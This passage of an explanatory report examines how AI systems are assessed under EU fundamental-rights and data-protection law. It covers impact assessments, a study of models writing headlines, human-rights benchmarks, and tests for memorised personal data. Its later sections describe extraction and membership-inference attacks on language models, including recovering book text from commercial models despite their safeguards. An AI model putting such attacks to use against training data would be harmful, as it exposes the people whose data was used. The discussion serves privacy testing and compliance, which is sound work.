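| Storage limits | Documents | The schedule for deleting old applications |
| Actors and data transfers | Documents | Contracts with the software supplier and its hosting company |
| Opinion of data subjects | Documents | Records of meetings with applicants, and of what the city changed afterwards |
| Fairness | Judgement, with help from tests | Whether the system treats applicants in a way they could reasonably expect |
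| Necessity and proportionality | Judgement | Whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion |
| Gravity of harm and effort to reverse it | Judgement | How badly a wrong refusal affects someone, and what it takes to put right |

Legal basis is the clearest example of a requirement that cannot be checked by testing a system's behaviour alone. Two cities could run identical software with identical error rates even if only one had a statute authorising the processing. A lawyer would have to read the statute to judge whether it covers the new use, and another lawyer might disagree.

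A simple check can reveal some errors in documents. For example, the deletion schedule may say that the city erases applications after two years. Counting the older applications in the database would test this, though someone would also have to check backups and the supplier's copies. If the supplier has used the applications to train a model, the model may retain traces of the data even after the rows are deleted.

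Some entries that look factual require both an experiment and a judgement. One opening question in the template, answered by ticking "Yes" or "No", is whether the organisation could obtain the same results with less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). To answer properly, the city could train one version of the system on real applications and another on synthetic ones, then run both on the same cases. If the first makes the right decision in 91% of cases and the second in 90%, someone must still decide whether these are "the same results". That decision might change if most of the additional errors affected disabled applicants.

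The same applies to proportionality. A test can show that reading applicants' bank statements raises accuracy by two points and speeds up payments by a given amount, but not whether these gains justify letting the city see what everyone on a low income buys. Still, an assessor will judge this better with the two-point figure than with a supplier's assurance that the bank data are "essential".

The form's DPIA part takes up about 40 pages, including 18 on data security, while its part on fundamental rights takes up five. A short FRIA is not necessarily a poor one. Rijo reports that the Polytechnic University of Turin concluded from the Catalan cases that organisations could avoid long checklists. But staff who reach the questions about housing, equality or children's rights after 59 pages about data may answer them in the same terms.

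Timing limits how useful a test can be. The template covers seven phases, from research to deployment, and, as in Canada, the early ones may come before there is a system to run. A city that buys a finished product could test it before launch, but Article 27 also allows the city to rely on an earlier FRIA in similar cases or on an existing assessment by the provider. If the provider tested the system on applicants in another country, the results may be weak evidence of how it will work for couriers in this city. Before relying on them, the city should at least compare the two populations and run a sample of its own cases.

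### Better design or more paperwork

There is little evidence about the quality of completed assessments, and the clearest complaint concerns DPIAs. By law, a DPIA should already consider effects on rights other than data protection. But Rijo reports that the May 2026 note concludes from DPIA practice that assessors pay little attention to these other rights and end up using data-protection categories to justify decisions about them. In the housing case, an assessor might write that the city encrypts applicants' records and conclude that the risk is low, although encryption does not help an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses.

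Researchers at Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA) in 2021 for the Dutch interior ministry. Between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, Dutch government bodies applied it to 15 of their algorithms. The university's *FRAIA in action* (2024) reports that some organisations struggled to find a suitable case because they could not always tell whether a technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. The report proposes a quick preliminary scan to help them.

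That difficulty matters for every method that rates rights one by one, because a right that nobody selects gets no rating. Assessors also have many rights to consider. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies, and argue that AI could affect every substantive right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though not equally. They also stress intersectionality, the way disadvantages combine. For example, an assessor who checks effects on women and on migrants separately may miss a harm that falls on migrant women.

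The Dutch pilots also provide the best evidence for assessments. In an interview in the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), two of the people behind the report said that participants were "always positively surprised" by the process and its outcome. This suggests that officials found the discussions useful, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithms became safer. Some of the organisations had been eager to take part, and the university that reported on the pilots had also developed the method. A stronger study would compare error rates, complaints and successful appeals before and after an assessment, ideally alongside similar systems that were not assessed.

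Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, compared ten FRIA methods in 2024. The comparison can help an organisation choose a form, but it can't show how well people fill it in. The main recommendations in *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), include guidance on using FRIAs and a better evidence base.

Assessments could plausibly improve design. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* that a technology is easiest to change early, before its harms are obvious and organisations depend on it. If the city discovers the problem with irregular earnings before it signs a contract, it can demand a different design. After launch, it may have to reopen thousands of decisions. The paper supports its wider case for regulation with examples from aviation and medicine,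 including the American rules that made clinical trials compulsory after the thalidomide disaster. The clinical trial example supports testing more than questionnaires, because a trial observes what a drug does to patients.

Critics fear that organisations will write whatever lets them launch their AI systems. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights produced a guide to FRIAs partly to prevent this. ECNL's announcement of the guide, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), calls the temptation to reduce FRIAs to a simple checklist "strong and inherently dangerous". A standard template may increase that temptation, but without one, each deployer would choose its own questions, making the answers hard for outsiders to compare.

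Critics can also point to the history of Article 27. According to Buchynskyi's master's thesis, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment as Human Rights Protection Tool* (2026), the European Commission's original proposal contained no FRIA, and the European Parliament added one for all deployers of high-risk systems. The final negotiations then narrowed the duty and removed requirements for an explicit mitigation plan, detailed consideration of vulnerability and involvement of the people affected. The city can therefore meet the wording of Article 27 without speaking to any applicants.

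Buchynskyi also notes that the AI Act's schedule of fines leaves out Article 27. This weakens the duty, but the Act also requires member states to set penalties for infringements in general, so national law may include penalties for breaching Article 27. The city faces a clearer risk if it has no DPIA, because the GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, though member states may limit fines on public bodies.

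The city can submit a FRIA without anyone approving it, because Article 27 requires it to notify the market surveillance authority but not to wait for a reply. National human rights institutions could provide some of the missing scrutiny. Their European network, ENNHRI (2025), argues that they are well placed to advise on FRIAs because of their mandate to monitor fundamental rights and their role under Article 77 of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, that article allows a designated rights authority to request a technical test of a high-risk system when the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law. If the city's FRIA rated the risk to couriers as low but couriers kept losing their benefit, such an authority could request this test.

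## How has human rights due diligence been turned into measurements of models?

Human rights due diligence is the process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports its effects on human rights. It comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles are an international standard meant for every company, whereas the DPIA and the FRIA come from EU law and apply only to certain organisations and uses. Researchers have used the Principles to design an experiment that measured what language models do when they write headlines. Others have built benchmarks from human rights treaties and declarations, but these mostly measure how models reason about rights, which is weaker evidence of what happens to people.

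### How the UN ranks risks to people

The 31 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to remedy. They are not legally binding, though national laws often forbid the same conduct. The United Nations divides due diligence into four activities: assessing actual and possible effects on people, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and communicating what the company has done. Under the principles, a company should consult the people it may affect and repeat the assessment before major decisions, such as launching a product. It should also track its response with qualitative and quantitative indicators, which could include the results of tests of a model.

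"Risk" here means risk to people rather than to the company's profits or reputation. The severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (the limits on restoring them to a situation at least as good as before). The United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) explains that one of these factors can be enough to make a harm severe. Suppose a translation program garbles a refugee's account of persecution, so the authorities reject her asylum claim. The harm is severe even if the program never makes another mistake, and it may be impossible to undo once the authorities have deported her.

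Practitioners such as BSR add likelihood as a fourth factor. The United Nations guide already mentions probability, but it gives severity the most weight and uses probability mainly to help decide which possible harms to address first. FRIA methods, by contrast, combine likelihood and severity in a table. Under the Guiding Principles, a company cannot dismiss a grave harm just because it is improbable, or offset a harm in one area with a benefit in another.

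### How companies assess AI products

Under the UN's procedure, a company first identifies whom its product may affect and which rights are at stake. It then predicts how the product could harm those people, drawing on human rights experts and the people themselves. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) reports that most work explicitly addressing human rights risk in AI looks at policies, regulation and business practices, and relies on qualitative assessment. Such an assessment might warn that a publisher's headline tool could spread falsehoods, but it would not show how often the tool does so.

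Raman and colleagues developed a way to measure this. Their study and the benchmark studies described below were academic research rather than companies' own assessments. They show how a company could use model tests in due diligence, but not whether any does.

### Five models write headlines

The method has three steps: choosing a task, designing metrics and analysing the rights at stake. The evaluator starts from a real use of the model, because whether an output is harmful can depend on the setting, and then works out how the output reaches people. The evaluator gives priority to tasks that are common in practice, affect many people or affect vulnerable people.

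The researchers chose political journalism and two rights, access to information and freedom of thought. They tested headlines because newsrooms already use language models to write them and many people read only the headline. From each of 14 news outlets across the political spectrum, they collected one article about Donald Trump's false claim, in the September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. They then had five models write headlines for the articles, using twelve versions of the prompt. The versions varied in whether they requested Associated Press style, whether they asked for a summary, and whether they described the headline as "clear, unbiased", as "factual, informative" or not at all.

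To measure the risk to access to information, the researchers sorted the headlines into three types. An explicit correction states that the claim is false. An implicit correction casts doubt on it, as in "Ohio Leaders Deny Claims of Haitian Migrants Eating Pets". An uncorrected headline does neither, as in "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets". The researchers used these types to measure scale, treating uncorrected headlines as the most harmful. They used the share of each type to measure likelihood. To measure scope, they counted how many uncorrected headlines mentioned Haitians, immigrants or migrants. They left remediability out of the metrics because it depends on the organisation using the model.

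Overall, 53.3% of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% corrected it implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it.

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction | Uncorrected headlines that mention ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 71.8% |
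| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 62.9% |

The best model depends on the measure. Claude made the most explicit corrections and Gemini the fewest, while GPT-4o left the fewest headlines uncorrected and LLaMA the most. Raman and colleagues were concerned that Claude mentioned ethnicity so often when it left the claim uncorrected. But multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all headlines that both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity. That share is about 7% for GPT-4o, 10% for Claude and 17% for LLaMA, and Claude's is lower than those of three of the other four models.

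To assess freedom of thought, the researchers measured whether a model changed the political slant of the original headline. They converted each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to place the headline on a left-right political scale. The models significantly strengthened the original slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini strengthened it most often (5.8%) and Claude least often (0.5%).

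In the last step, the researchers used these results to rate the risk to each right. They rated the risk to access to information as medium in scale, high in scope and medium in likelihood, and the risk to freedom of thought as high in scale, medium in scope and high in likelihood. They judged remediability to be limited for both rights, partly because people may see a headline on social media and never see a correction.

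### Weak links in the ratings

Two of the researchers labelled 120 generated headlines and the 14 originals by hand. They agreed strongly, with an average kappa of 0.802, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. A keyword program labelled the full set. Its accuracy against the human labels was 0.786, so it got roughly one label in five wrong. These errors could easily account for the one-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude in uncorrected headlines. The 12-point gap between GPT-4o and LLaMA is harder to explain this way, unless the program misread LLaMA's wording more often.

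The "no correction" category is also broader than it sounds. One of the paper's examples is a headline in which the mayor of Findlay, another Ohio city, says the city is managing its growing Haitian population "Amid Springfield Controversy". The headline does not repeat the claim about pets, so it contains little to correct, yet it falls into the same category as a headline that repeats the claim as news.

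The 18.5% figure should be compared with the rate for journalists. On a plain reading, four of the 14 original headlines (29%), from Fox, the Columbus Dispatch, the Toledo Blade and Russia Today, also contain no correction. Fourteen headlines are too few to give a reliable rate, but the comparison matters because the United Nations guide defines an adverse impact as one that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. If a newsroom's editors would have left the claim uncorrected just as often, it is hard to say that the model reduced readers' access to information.

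The metrics for the two rights can also conflict. The Columbus Dispatch ran a headline saying that Haitians and other residents were responding to being at the centre of the immigration debate. A model replaced it with "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The new headline is better for access to information because it casts doubt on Trump's claims. But the paper gives it as an example of a reversed political slant, which counts as a risk to freedom of thought.

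Raman and colleagues also changed what two of the UN's factors mean. The UN's scope includes the number of people affected, but a mention of Haitians in a headline shows only who might be harmed. Irremediability concerns whether anyone can repair a harm afterwards, whereas the study's version of remediability also includes review by editors, who may catch a mistake before publication. A newsroom could test its editors as the city in the housing example could test its caseworkers, but measuring repair would be much harder. Someone would have to find readers who believed the claim, check whether a later correction changed their minds, and find out what had happened to Haitian families in Springfield in the meantime.

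The step from a percentage to a likelihood rating has the least support. The paper gives no thresholds for "low", "medium" and "high". It rates an uncorrected rate of 18.5% as a "medium" likelihood, but rates the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as "high" even though the models strengthened the political slant in only 3.0% of cases. The high rating seems to reflect how often the models added references to ethnicity, but when a story is about Haitians, it is debatable whether mentioning them interferes with a reader's freedom of thought. Under the method, evaluators should also combine the failure rate with how often people use a model for the task, but the "medium" rating used only the failure rate.

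All the results concern one news story, in English, about American politics. The falsehood was also unusually easy to recognise, since the debate's moderators quickly corrected it and most of the original headlines cast doubt on it. A model might do worse with a new falsehood that the article itself reports as fact. Raman and colleagues defend the narrow focus by saying they designed the method for companies that assess their own products and only need conclusions about their own setting. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but a publisher would still have to test many kinds of story before relying on the result.

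"Metrics alone do not constitute claims about human rights risk", the researchers write, but metrics do provide structured evidence for such claims. The strength of a claim depends on how reliable the metric is and how people use the model. The researchers also warn that a company might adopt the method for public relations, or pay attention only to harms that are easy to count.

### Can models reason about human rights law?

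*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can analyse a possible violation as a human rights lawyer would. The pilot version of its benchmark, HumRightsBench, covers the right to water. In one scenario, residents of a poor settlement depend on a few public taps that often run dry, while water from private wells is unsafe and costs several days' wages. The model answers questions covering four steps of legal reasoning.

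| Step | What the model has to do | Scoring | Accuracy of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the issue | Say which obligation the state violated and what kind of failure occurred | Multiple choice | 47.3–54.0% for the obligation, 59.5–71.0% for the failure |
| Recall the rule | Choose the rule that applies best | Multiple choice | 71.5–77.4% |
| Apply the rules | Rank a list of rules by relevance | Closeness to the order in the answer key | 18.0–24.0% |
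| Propose remedies | List up to ten things the state could do | Similarity in meaning to reference answers | 52.0–63.0% |

Gemini 3 had the highest overall accuracy at 57.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 50.8%. Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model that organisations can run themselves, scored 33.9%. The researchers ran the tests in May 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about newer models.

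The low scores for applying the rules may owe as much to the questions as to the models. A ranking of five rules counts as correct only if at most one pair is in the wrong order. Models are told to rank the rules by relevance, but the answer key always puts binding treaties above non-binding guidance. A model that ranked the UN's detailed guidance on water above two more general treaties would therefore fail, although a lawyer might well consult that guidance first. Experts' average approval of these questions was only 63%, compared with 91% for the questions on recalling a rule.

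The expert validation was also incomplete. Thais and colleagues recruited 16 human rights experts as volunteer reviewers, but so many dropped out that three scenarios received no ratings. The scores for remedies are the least reliable. Two people rated 40 of the models' answers so that the researchers could set a pass mark for the automatic scoring, but they agreed on which answers were good enough barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.02).

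HumRightsBench asks a model to judge a state's conduct, rather than to make decisions about anyone's water supply. Like other tests of legal knowledge, it therefore does not show how the model behaves. An evaluator could test behaviour by giving the model a water company's customer records and checking whether it disconnects families who cannot afford to pay.

The benchmark may be more useful for checking the tools that assessors use. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence has adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It supports the Council's Framework Convention on AI, and public bodies and companies can use it throughout a system's deployment. Thais and colleagues note that HUDERIA has no empirical basis for judging whether a language model can reason about the rights involved. If an assessor uses a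 language model to help, a model that identifies the wrong obligation about half the time could easily miss the main risk.

### When rights conflict

Governments often restrict one right to protect another or to serve a different public aim. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how readily eleven models accept such restrictions. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each right had a minor and a severe restriction, each set in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. Translations into seven other languages brought the total to 1,152 scenarios. The models either rated the restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or wrote a free answer, which GPT-4.1 graded on the same scale.

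The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. But property and freedom of movement, which the study counts as civil and political rights, were among the rights that models were most willing to restrict. A higher score is not necessarily worse, because human rights law allows governments to limit many rights when this is necessary and proportionate. An order to leave a flooding town restricts freedom of movement but may save lives, whereas no emergency justifies torture. The benchmark does not specify which restrictions would be lawful, so a model's average score cannot show whether it respects rights.

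The findings on consistency are stronger because they don't depend on knowing the correct answers. Whether a curfew is justified should not depend on the language of the question, yet GPT-3.5's average score was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Most of the models were also more accepting of restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Machine translation may account for some of the difference, although the researchers translated the scenarios back into English and found most of the meaning intact.

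Instructions had a large effect too. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to act as a staunch defender of government authority, its average score rose from 2.27 to nearly 5. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 under the same instruction. A company should therefore test a model with the instructions its product will use.

The form of the answer also affected the results. Samway and colleagues compared eleven models with four people on 20 scenarios. No model differed significantly from the people when picking a number, but nine did when writing free answers, mostly because they accepted more restrictions. This suggests that a multiple-choice test could make a model look more cautious about restrictions than it is in conversation. However, the comparison was small and the grading of free answers was rough. Two people who graded 100 of them gave the same score only 56% of the time, though their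 scores were within one point of each other in 95% of cases.

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) judged models' answers directly against the Universal Declaration. Two of the researchers wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles, then labelled the answers of four models. They classed 42.1% of Grok's answers as "misaligned" with the Declaration, 35.8% of Gemini's, 11.2% of ChatGPT's and 10.2% of those from Fanar, a Qatari model. Although Fanar had the lowest share of misaligned answers, only 50.3% of its answers were fully aligned, against 73.1% of ChatGPT's, and 12.5% were refusals or otherwise impossible to grade. Four of the paper's five authors work at the university that developed Fanar. The questions were deliberately confrontational, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

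Some of the labels are legally debatable. One question was whether the authorities could justifiably detain someone who had made credible death threats in public but had not committed violence. Grok and Gemini supported detention with judicial oversight. The researchers marked both answers as misaligned because they saw this as detaining someone for something they might do. But Article 9 of the Declaration prohibits arbitrary detention, and in many countries a credible death threat is already a crime. The two annotators had also written the questions, so their close agreement (a kappa of 0.801) shows that they applied a similar standard but doesn't establish whether a court would apply it.

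Automating the grading would not solve this problem. The best model judge matched the researchers' labels on about 90% of the clear-cut answers, so it would probably repeat many of their mistakes. The judges' labels differed sharply on 711 borderline answers that the researchers had labelled "partially aligned". With the same instructions, ChatGPT classed 62.3% of them as misaligned and Fanar classed 90.8% as aligned, so a developer could turn a mostly bad result on these answers into a mostly good one by changing the judge.

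## Which data-protection duties can be tested on a model?

The GDPR's duties apply only to personal data, so a tester first has to ask whether a trained model contains any. Suppose a letting agency trains a chatbot on emails from its tenants. The emails are personal data, and so is any chatbot answer that gives details about a tenant. The model itself is a file of several billion numbers. A tenant may be able to have her details erased from that file if it contains personal data. Otherwise, her rights cover only the stored emails and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

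### Do language models store personal data?

In its *Discussion Paper* of July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that language models do not store personal data. Software splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context, but the full name is not stored anywhere in the file. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they relate to particular people. The authority saw no such link in word fragments or the statistical relationships between them.

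Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce training text. Hamburg replied that a model can produce a matching text by coincidence, and that extraction attacks take expertise, money and usually a copy of the training data to check the results against. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Hamburg doubted that these attacks would qualify.

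Five months later, the European Data Protection Board took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepted that models usually contain no separate records about people, but said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can use.

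Hamburg's argument about tokens is weaker than its argument about effort. An ordinary text file also stores characters as numbers that carry no information about a person on their own, yet the file can contain personal data. Hamburg points out that no key can restore the whole training set from a model, but a tenant is affected even if only her own email can be recovered. The argument about effort can be tested. Germany's federal data protection commissioner has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

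Under the EDPB's approach, test results are part of the legal assessment, but a controller cannot rely on them alone. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the controller took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may conclude that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

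CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a guide from the French data protection authority, sets out a procedure for checking whether a model has memorised personal data. The provider first looks for warning signs, such as names in the training data, duplicates, unusual records and many parameters relative to the amount of data. In most cases, it then has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. A few quick prompts can prove that a model has memorised something, but they cannot rule out memorisation.

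CNIL is also developing software for these tests with France's cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital expertise and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. According to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026), no common framework exists for coding such tests, and published methods often need a lot of work before a company can use them. The partners planned to start trials with companies and public bodies in April 2026.

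### Extracting training text

To test for extraction, researchers usually give a model the beginning of a training document, often 50 tokens, and check whether it reproduces the text that follows word for word. A match can be a lucky guess, since if an email begins "Thank you for your", most models will get the next word right without having seen that email.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by adding a comparison group. They collect similar texts that the model cannot have seen, run the same procedure on both sets and record how probable the model considers each correct continuation. They then calculate

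p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of comparison texts and k is the number that score at least as high as the text under test. With 999 comparison texts, a training text that outscores all of them gets a p of 0.001. If the two groups are properly matched, a text that the model never saw has at most a 0.1% chance of doing so well. With only 19 comparison texts, the lowest possible p is 0.05.

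The comparison changes the results a good deal for short continuations. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on. The false-positive rate was 1.84%, so prediction alone could explain about 24% of the apparent extractions. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

This is a problem for privacy testing because many personal facts are short. If the letting agency's chatbot gives a tenant's correct postcode, it may have memorised it from her email or guessed it from the agency's usual area. A tester should ask the same question about similar tenants whose emails were not in the training data. If the chatbot gets their postcodes right just as often, the test provides no evidence of memorisation, although revealing a correct guess may still harm the tenant.

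A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel could be reproduced verbatim with near certainty within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

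The 12.3% figure is probably more relevant to the EDPB's test, since nobody is reasonably likely to make 10²¹ attempts. But the limit of 100,000 was only an illustration, and better techniques can make extraction easier. Safeguards do not remove the risk either. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering text from four commercial models that had them. Both studies used books, so their percentages do not apply directly to tenants' emails, which are less likely to appear many times in the training data.

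### Guessing whose data a model was trained on

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. It can reveal something sensitive without extracting any text. If the letting agency trained a model only on emails from tenants in arrears, anyone who learned that a person's email was included would know that person had owed rent. The attack relies on the fact that models tend to assign higher probability to texts they were trained on.

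Researchers often summarise an attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. But someone trying to identify individuals needs to know what share of the training records the attack finds (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few other records (a low false-positive rate).

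Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are in the training data. An attack that finds half of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 500 people who are in the data and 9,900 who are not, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. An attack that finds only 5% of the people in the data but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 50 who are in the data and 99 who are not. About a third of its flags would be correct, which is a much greater threat to those 50 people.

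Early studies reported fairly high success on language models, but many used older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. An attack could therefore do well by recognising when a text was written. *LLM Dataset Inference* reported in 2024 that one method's AUC fell from nearly 0.7 on such a dataset to about 0.5 when both groups came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets from earlier studies with a program that counted words without querying the model, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

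Better-controlled studies have found weaker attacks. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to compare how models behave with and without a given text in their training data. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It reached 0.797 for one model trained on the same data ten times, so a small company that repeatedly trains a model on its own emails may face a greater risk than these averages suggest.

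*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 membership-inference attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members of the training data on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Attacks became more successful as models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, but did not improve much after that. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42, so a poorly designed test can be badly misleading.

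A membership inference attack with low average success can still expose some people in the training data, and a positive result for one person is weak evidence that the model was trained on her data. Hayes and colleagues found that the verdict on a text could easily flip with the random order of the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) adds that it is hard to find suitable non-members, texts known to be absent from the training data, since even a developer's stated cutoff date may be wrong. If a tenant wants to know whether the agency used her emails, the agency's training records are better evidence than an attack on the model.

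Membership inference and extraction attacks also measure different things. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Yet extracting even the easiest of those 713 with a 90% chance of success would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. A model that resists extraction can therefore still reveal who was in its training data, so a tester needs to check for both.

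### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Developers usually achieve it by limiting each record's influence during training and adding random noise. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

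A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, while δ (delta) allows a small departure from the main limit. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0, and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the agency used a tenant's email. What the attacker learns from the model can multiply or divide those odds by at most e¹, or about 2.72, so the probability can rise to at most 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%, and fall to no less than 27%.

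| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The differential privacy guarantee covers every attack on the model, including ones nobody has invented yet. It also limits membership inference at low false-positive rates. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most 0.27% of members.

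A test can disprove a claimed differential-privacy guarantee ε but cannot confirm it. If repeated experiments show that an attack reliably finds 10% of training-set members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, when δ is 0. If the attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Confirming the guarantee requires a mathematical proof and a check that the developer's code follows it.

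No value of ε is a legal threshold. The EDPB asks whether the likelihood of obtaining someone's data is insignificant, which depends on who can access the model, what else they know and what an attack would cost, none of which ε measures. CNIL recommends training methods with "acceptable levels of differential privacy" but gives no number. As the table shows, attackers with different prior beliefs can end up with very different probabilities under the same ε.

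The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each email is a record and a tenant wrote ten, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each email weakens to ε = 10 for the tenant. With a prior of 50%, the limit is then above 99.99%, which is almost no protection. Because ε is only an upper limit, a large value does not prove that the model leaks data, but an authority would need other evidence that the risk was insignificant.

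### Which evidence each duty needs

Most of the GDPR's duties concern what the organisation does, so testing the model can answer only part of the question.

| Duty | What a test of the model can show | What the organisation's records can show | What neither can settle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Whether a model trained on less personal data works as well | The legal basis claimed for each stage | Whether the agency's interests outweigh the tenants' |
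| Purpose limitation | Whether the chatbot shares information in the wrong setting | The purposes stated when the agency collected the data | Whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one |
| Minimisation | How much performance falls without certain data | What the agency collected and filtered out | How much performance justifies using more data |
| Accuracy | Whether statements about real people are true | Sources and past corrections | How accurate the answers need to be for their purpose |
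| Security | Whether known attacks recover data | Who can reach the model and its training data | Whether the protection is appropriate to the risk |
| Access | Very little, since a model cannot reliably list what it holds about someone | Stored emails, data sources and replies to requests | What the agency owes if it cannot tell whether the model retains her data |
| Rectification | Whether a false statement returns | What the agency changed after a complaint | Whether blocking a statement counts as correcting it |
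| Erasure | Whether the tester can still detect traces | Deletion from datasets and any retraining | Whether the remaining risk is insignificant |

Tests can help assess whether a company has a lawful basis for using personal data, but they cannot settle the question. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" must show that it has a lawful and genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's interests or rights do not override it. Experiments can inform only the second condition. If a model trained without personal data serves the purpose just as effectively, the EDPB considers the personal data unnecessary.

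As with the synthetic applications in the housing example, someone must decide what counts as effective. The EDPB cites the opinion of an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice, in a case about a German register of foreign residents. He argued that an alternative need only perform adequately, even if the existing system works better. By that standard, a chatbot trained on invented emails might be good enough even if it were slightly less accurate, but it would fail a test that required equal effectiveness.

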